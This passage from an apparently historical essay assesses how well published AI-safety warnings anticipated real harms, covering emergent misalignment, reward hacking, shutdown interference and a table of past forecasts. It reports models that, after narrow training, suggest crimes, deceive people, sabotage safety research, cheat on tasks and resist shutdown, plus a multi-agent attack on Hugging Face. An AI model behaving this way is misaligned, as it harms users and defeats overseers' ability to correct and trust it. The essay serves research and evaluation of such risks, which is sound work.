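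Outside researchers found this in an experiment before anyone had traced a serious incident to it, so it comes closer to anticipation than *Gender Shades* does. Companies also followed it up quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* credited the outside researchers and extended their work. OpenAI staff trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice on car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model then suggested robbing a bank. The staff got similar results with wrong advice in other subjects, and with reinforcement learning on a model that reasons before answering.

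OpenAI could also examine the model's internal activity, which Betley's group could not do with GPT-4o. It found a pattern that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, such as villains in fiction. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. In this experiment, training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to stop a model that had learned from insecure code from giving misaligned answers. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues later published the work at a leading conference as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

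OpenAI proposed watching for the pattern during training as an early warning, but did not report having started. Another OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, suggests that the misbehaving models have also lost some of the activity associated with being a helpful assistant. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across the questions researchers ask.

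Anthropic connected the finding to the older warning about reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, reports that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The researchers largely prevented this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which kept it from associating cheating with being bad in general. Anthropic said that it had begun using this method to train Claude. This is unusually direct evidence that a published finding led a company to change how it trains its models, within nine months. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the change has prevented any harm.

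Two other concerns have partly come true. Since 2025 researchers have found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, a behaviour related to the one Orseau and Armstrong tried to prevent in "Safely Interruptible Agents". Researchers have also found that a model's written reasoning often shows what it is doing, but can omit important influences on its answer or become harder to read as training changes.

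### The record so far

| Subject | Published | Observed | What people did | What publication added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | June 2016, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley | In games by 2016, in o3 in 2025, and at Hugging Face in July 2026 | Studied it for years, then extended monitoring after the attack | A shared definition that outsiders could test |
| Malicious use | February 2018, by 26 authors, including staff of Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI | Six of 19 kinds of attack clearly, between 2018 and 2025 | Tried staged release, sold access through APIs and closed criminals' accounts | A list that others can check, misses included |
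| Emotional reliance | April 2024, by Google DeepMind and academics | On a small scale before publication, and widely in 2025 | Added tests and limits for teenagers, mostly after deaths and lawsuits | Little that is visible from outside |
| Errors in gender recognition | February 2018, by researchers at MIT and Microsoft | Already present | All three named companies released better versions | Pressure on the companies it named |
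| Emergent misalignment | February 2025, by independent and university researchers | In experiments, from 2025 | OpenAI investigated the cause, and Anthropic changed its training | The discovery itself, and methods others could repeat |

### Hindsight

A table like this makes published warnings look more accurate than they probably are. People remember *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partly because reward hacking turned out to matter. A paper from the same year about a danger that never appeared would be much harder to find now. If researchers publish 200 warnings, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, about ten will come true by luck, and a history that covered only those ten would make the researchers look good at prediction.

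The 2018 report gives some protection against selective quotation, because its 19 items are all on one list. Someone could quote only the six hits or only the six items with no clear case, but a reader of the whole list would see both. A better test would start from warnings that were not chosen for their fame, such as the NeurIPS impact statements of 2020. Researchers could draw 200 at random, hide the authors' names and ask people to judge which predicted harms had occurred.

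Vague warnings cause a different problem, because many events would seem to confirm them. One way to weigh a correct forecast is to compare how likely a well-informed person and an uninformed one would have been to get it right. To use invented figures, if a well-informed person in 2018 had a 99 per cent chance of being right that criminals would use AI, and an uninformed one 97 per cent, a correct forecast would multiply the odds that the forecaster was well informed by only 99/97, or about 1.02. If the chances were 20 and 2 per cent for a forecast that fraudsters would impersonate colleagues on a video call, being right would multiply those odds by ten. This is why the video call forecast deserves more credit than the general claim that AI would make attacks cheaper and more frequent.

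By this standard, the 2016 prediction falls in the middle. It was more than a general worry because it gave a mechanism and a direction, but it gave no date, rate or type of system. The same definition covers both a boat going in circles and 700 agents attacking a company. An engineer who read it in 2016 would have known to expect cheating, but not that agents would organise it together.

The last difficulty is that the same knowledge might have spread without publication. Any company that trains models by rewarding them will sooner or later notice them cheating, because cheating produces results that are useless to its customers. Amodei and colleagues cite much older cases of such cheating, including a circuit that evolved under a computer's control. It was supposed to keep time, but instead picked up radio signals from a nearby PC. OpenAI could have learned about emotional reliance from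 its own users, and it warned about this in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, eight months before it released the sycophantic update.

Publication probably made the most difference when the people who found the problem did not work for the company that could fix it. Without a public paper, Buolamwini and Gebru could have done little more than complain to three companies, one of which employed Gebru. Betley's group could have told OpenAI privately about emergent misalignment, but Anthropic might then have heard about it much later. The companies already had the experts and the evidence on reward hacking. Publication helped outsiders more in that case, because METR could test o3 and publish how often it cheated.

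Asking people what they expect before they hear a result helps guard against hindsight bias. Before releasing the paper, Betley's group showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, so it would be wrong to claim now that they had been obvious.

Nobody seems to have run such a survey before the Hugging Face incident. The closest substitute is how specialists reacted afterwards. Ajeya Cotra had written about the risks of advanced AI for years before she helped investigate the attack. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she discussed what had surprised her and called the incident "absolutely wild". When the attack happened, the general warning had been public for ten years and METR's findings about o3 for thirteen months.
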